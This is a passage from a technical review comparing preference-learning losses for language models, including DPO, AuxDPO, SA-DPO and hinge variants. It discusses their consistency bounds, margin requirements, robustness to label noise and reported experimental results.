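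*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* describes DPO's compromise as a projection. When labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO selects, from the implicit rewards the model can represent, the one whose predicted preference probabilities have the smallest average KL divergence from the true ones, weighted by how often each pair appears. In the paper's three-response example, the policy is proportional to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1) and the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. When the data often compares the first response with the third, DPO raises θ, which makes the second response less likely even though it has the highest reward.

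The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, keeps the logistic loss but adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty confines these numbers to combinations that do not change the RLHF solution near the reference policy. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.3 per cent of the exam questions in MMLU-Pro correctly with AuxDPO, 31.7 per cent with IPO and 27.1 per cent with DPO. In this test, relaxing the restriction on the rewards helped more than changing the shape of the loss.

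RLHF does not always avoid the problem. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives an example in which exact DPO misses the best policy in its class, but also points out that RLHF's performance suffers when the reward model is more limited than the policy model.

### A theorem about nearly identical responses

Mohri and Zhong prove that no standard surrogate has a useful consistency bound for a class with three properties:

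- The class contains a model that scores all responses equally, as the reference policy's implicit reward does.
- For any single labelled pair, some model in the class ranks it correctly.
- For any ε > 0, there are two different responses to which no model in the class gives a margin larger than ε in size.

They call the third property equicontinuity and motivate it with near-synonyms. They show that if Γ is continuous at zero and the bound holds for every data distribution, then Γ(z) ≥ 1 for every z ≥ 0. Such a bound gives no information, because an excess ranking error cannot exceed 1.

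The proof needs only one pair. Take two responses whose margin cannot exceed ε in size, and suppose that the data contain only this pair and that every rater prefers the second response. With a single pair, both minimisability gaps are zero. Some model ranks the pair correctly, so the lowest ranking error is 0. The model that scores all responses equally produces a tie, which Mohri and Zhong count as a preference for the first response, so its ranking error is 1. Its surrogate loss is ℓ(0), while no model in the class can get below ℓ(ε). The bound therefore requires

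1 ≤ Γ(ℓ(0) − ℓ(ε))

and letting ε go to zero gives Γ(0) ≥ 1. With the logistic loss and ε = 0.01, a model within 0.005 of the lowest possible risk can still get every label wrong.

The argument requires only that the loss is continuous and never increases, so it gives no reason to prefer unbounded losses to bounded ones. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Ranking with Abstention*, had already proved a version that covers the hinge, exponential and sigmoid losses.

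A logistic loss near zero guarantees a low ranking error. Each misranked pair has a loss of at least 0.69, so if the average loss is 0.01, at most 1.4 per cent of pairs are misranked. Mohri and Zhong also write that the ranking error can be arbitrarily high even when the surrogate loss is reduced to zero, but this does not follow from their proof. There, the logistic loss stays near 0.69, and only its excess over the best model's loss goes to zero.

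### Ties and the worst case

If a tie counted as half an error, the equal-scoring model would have a ranking error of ½, and the same proof would give only Γ(z) ≥ ½. Mao and colleagues obtain this weaker bound in a setting with that convention. The proof also works without a tie, because applying the second property to the same responses in reverse order gives a model that ranks the pair strictly wrongly. This model's error is 1 under either convention, and its excess surrogate risk is at most ℓ(−ε) − ℓ(ε), which also tends to zero.

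The theorem depends heavily on the choice of data. It puts all the weight on a pair of responses that the model can barely distinguish. If such pairs made up 2 per cent of a dataset, they could add at most two percentage points to the error rate. The theorem also requires raters to agree on the pair. When two responses mean almost the same thing, η is usually close to ½, and a wrong ranking raises the expected error on that pair by only |2η − 1|. Pairs that differ very little in text but a lot in quality are more worrying, such as two calculations that differ in one digit.

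The three properties cannot all hold for a language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length. There are then finitely many pairs, so a single pair would have to satisfy the third property for every ε. All models would tie on that pair, and none could rank it correctly if the second response were better. A weaker result still holds if the least distinguishable pair allows margins of up to ε. Any valid Γ must then reach 1 by z = ℓ(−ε) − ℓ(ε), which equals ε for the logistic loss.

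Whether any pair has such a small limit depends on how large the network's weights can grow during training. Mohri and Zhong prove a positive result for DPO on finite, perfectly separable data, assuming that the model can multiply its logits (the scores it converts into probabilities) by any positive constant. Such scaling rules out equicontinuity because it turns a small difference in logits into a large one. The positive result therefore applies to models whose weights can grow indefinitely, while the negative theorem covers those with limited weights.

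Mao and colleagues obtain useful bounds for both bounded and unbounded losses when a ranker may abstain on close pairs for a fixed penalty. If a linear model can give every remaining pair a margin of at least 0.5, then Γ(z) is 2z for the hinge loss and about 2.2z for the sigmoid-shaped loss 1 − tanh(u).

Their experiment suggests that close pairs cause few of the errors in practice. A network trained to order CIFAR-10 images by class number misranked 8.33 per cent of pairs. Abstaining on close pairs, with each abstention counted as 0.1 of an error, reduced the total only to 8.25 per cent. The results at different abstention penalties imply that the network abstained on about 7 per cent of pairs and would have misranked about 11 per cent of those, compared with 8 per cent of the rest.

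### A required margin and SA-DPO

Mohri and Zhong's remedy is to require every margin to be at least γ in size. If the class meets this requirement and can reach both γ and −γ on each pair, the bound holds for a convex, non-increasing loss with Γ(z) = z/(ℓ(−γ) − ℓ(γ)). For the logistic loss, this is z/γ. But a continuous model cannot meet the requirement if its preference between two responses reverses as the prompt varies continuously, because the margin must pass through zero.

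They therefore put the requirement into the loss, replacing ℓ(u) with ℓ(u − γ). A misranked pair then costs at least ℓ(−γ), so

ranking error ≤ average of ℓ(u − γ) / ℓ(−γ)

The corresponding consistency bound has an extra term, the margin approximation gap, which grows when the class cannot reach the required margin.

Mohri and Zhong's negative theorem also applies to the shifted loss, which is still continuous and non-increasing, even though they call a margin necessary for consistency. On the single pair in the proof, the extra term is at least ℓ(ε − γ)/ℓ(−γ), which is almost 1, so the bound is again uninformative.

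A fixed γ also demands the same separation from a pair of paraphrases as from a good answer and a bad one. Structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) scales the requirement by a distance Δ between the responses:

−log σ(u − τ · Δ(y_w, y_l))

In the main experiments, Δ is one minus the cosine similarity of the two responses' embeddings, which are vectors that represent their meaning. With the experiments' value of τ = 3.4, a pair with Δ = 0.4 has a required margin of 1.36 and a gradient weight of 0.80 at u = 0. As Δ approaches zero, the loss approaches ordinary DPO, which has a weight of 0.5 at u = 0.

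Mohri and Zhong trained Llama 3 8B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and Qwen2.5 7B on Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, both public preference datasets. They compared SA-DPO with DPO and with SimPO, whose fixed margin of 0.7 equals SA-DPO's average margin. The table gives ranking accuracy on test pairs, averaged over five runs.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, less similar half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
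| UltraFeedback, more similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most similar fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Argilla, less similar half | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Argilla, more similar half | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO came first on every subset, although most of its leads over SimPO are close to one point. When PairRM, a model that compares two responses, compared answers to 200 prompts, the Qwen model trained with SA-DPO won 58.5 per cent of comparisons against the one trained with DPO. With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the result favours SA-DPO but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The test did not include SimPO.

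Mohri and Zhong's explanation for these gains is less convincing. They argue that DPO forces apart responses that mean the same thing, while SA-DPO relaxes the requirement. But DPO has no required margin to relax, and SA-DPO is always at least as demanding as DPO. In their test on 100 pairs of near-synonyms, they present SA-DPO's lower final loss as a success, but it separated the synonyms much further, with an average final margin of about 6.3 compared with about 1.7 for DPO. The improvement over DPO more likely comes from the greater weight on dissimilar pairs.

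### Ranking losses by their tails

Suppose a model can rank every pair correctly but cannot produce a margin above K. Under the shifted loss, it then pays at least ℓ(K − γ) on every pair, and the best possible bound on its ranking error is

ℓ(K − γ) / ℓ(−γ)

Mohri and Zhong call this ratio the margin-capacity profile and prefer losses that make it small. For the hinge loss raised to the power k, max(0, 1 − u)^k, the profile is (1 − K/(1 + γ))^k when γ > K. It falls as k rises, so the squared hinge has a better guarantee than the ordinary hinge, and the cubic hinge (k = 3) has a better one still. The logistic loss grows linearly at negative margins, and its profile is roughly 1 − K/γ. For a bounded loss, the numerator and denominator approach the same limit as γ grows, so the profile tends to 1, which Mohri and Zhong call a fundamental limitation.

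The next table evaluates the ratio for K = 2. The true ranking error is zero throughout.

| Loss | γ = 0 | γ = 4 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Cubic hinge | 0 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Squared hinge | 0 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Hinge | 0 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Savage | 0.06 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Sigmoid | 0.24 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

At γ = 4 and γ = 10, the bounded losses do worst, as Mohri and Zhong's analysis predicts. The profiles of the logistic loss and all the hinge losses also tend to 1 as γ grows with K fixed, but more slowly. Among these losses, only the exponential loss avoids this, because shifting it multiplies it by a constant. Every other loss has its lowest ratio at γ = 0, where the Savage loss beats the logistic loss. The bounded losses' disadvantage therefore comes from requiring a margin that the model cannot reach.

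The profile measures how loose an upper bound is, but a loss with a loose bound may still have a good minimiser. In the example with two pairs and one parameter, the sigmoid loss had the right minimiser, whereas the cubic hinge, like the other convex losses, would have moved t in the wrong direction.

Mohri and Zhong tested the ranking on Anthropic's dialogue data with γ = 1 and fine-tuning that adjusted relatively few parameters. Final ranking accuracy was 71.6 per cent for DPO, 94.5 per cent for IPO and 99.7 per cent for the cubic hinge. Raters disagree too often on these dialogues for any model to predict 99.7 per cent of new labels, so the figures probably reflect how quickly each loss fits its training labels, including the mistaken ones.

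### Why label noise reverses the ranking

The arguments for steep losses and for bounded ones rest on different assumptions about the labels. The tail ranking assumes that the model could rank every pair correctly and that no label is wrong. Every very negative margin is then a real mistake, so a large penalty at negative margins is harmless. The symmetry theorem allows random label flips and shows that they leave the minimiser of a symmetric loss unchanged in any class of models.

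Flipping 20 per cent of the labels removes most of the cubic hinge's advantage. With K = 2 and γ = 4, the lowest value of its bound rises from 0.22 to 0.71, while the logistic loss's rises from 0.53 to 0.72. The sigmoid loss's bound is still the loosest but hardly changes, from 0.90 to 0.92. On a wrong label at u = −5, the cubic hinge has a gradient weight of 108 even without a shift, compared with 0.99 for the logistic loss and 0.007 for the sigmoid loss.

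The tail ranking applies to models whose margins are limited in size but which can still order every pair correctly. The symmetry theorem also covers models that must get some pairs wrong. However, the unchanged minimiser may still be poor. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) shows that minimising the unhinged loss, 1 − u, can fail to find an accurate linear classifier even when a linear rule separates the clean data by a large margin.

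A convex loss cannot easily combine both advantages, since *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) finds that a linear loss is essentially the only convex loss immune to random label flips whatever the model class. Restricting the model further can still help. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proves that strong regularisation brings the solutions of standard convex losses close to that of the unhinged loss, which is linear. When regularisation keeps all margins near zero, the standard losses are almost linear too. DPO with a very small β and a short training run may gain some robustness in the same way.

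### Curvature and data coverage

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, ask how close a trained policy comes to a good policy, π*, rather than how many pairs it ranks correctly. They define π* as a policy in the class that minimises the conditional risk on every pair at once, and they assume that one exists. This assumption makes the surrogate's minimisability gap zero, so their theorem does not cover the compromises described above. Whether the assumption holds depends on the loss. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a class may contain π* for the logistic loss but not for the squared loss.

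They further assume that the loss is proper and that log-ratio differences never exceed R in size. A coverage constant C measures how well errors on the dataset's responses reveal errors on the responses that π* would produce. It is at most C if π* never gives a response more than C times the probability that the data source gives it. Finally, c is a lower bound on the curvature of the risk around π*. If a policy's risk is within ε of the minimum, then

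KL(π*, π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + ½e^R · Cε/c

Poor coverage and low curvature both weaken the guarantee. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the logistic loss has curvature σ(u)σ(−u), which shrinks exponentially at large margins of either sign. Agarwal and colleagues therefore favour the squared loss.

The theorem excludes the sigmoid loss, which is not proper. It can cover the Savage loss, but with a smaller constant. With β = 1 and R = 5, the guaranteed c is about 0.0066 for the logistic loss and 0.00009 for the Savage loss. The factor e^R appears for every loss, so the bound is informative only if the policy stays fairly close to the reference.

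Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model for 20,000 steps to summarise Reddit posts. They combined the logistic and squared losses with margins that included or omitted the reference policy, and tried three values of β. They used a larger language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, to compare the summaries with those of the initial policy. Both logistic versions peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. The squared versions improved about as fast at first and stayed stable. Including the reference policy gave the squared versions a small but consistent advantage.

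By the end of training, the average log-ratio difference with the reference policy was 73 under the logistic loss and 4.7 under the squared loss. The log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses fell in both cases, but much more sharply under the logistic loss, even though training included a small explicit KL penalty. The logistic loss used a β of 0.1, so a difference of 73 is a margin of 7.3, which corresponds to a predicted agreement of 99.9 per cent among raters.

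This collapse concerns large positive margins, where the squared loss pushes the margin back down and the logistic loss keeps pushing it up. Mohri and Zhong also rank the squared loss above the logistic one, but because it grows steeply at negative margins. The summarisation experiment therefore neither supports their tail ranking nor counts against a ceiling on the loss. Masnadi-Shirazi's tangent loss has a ceiling and is lowest at a finite margin, so it would also push down a margin that had grown too large, but neither group tested a loss of that kind.
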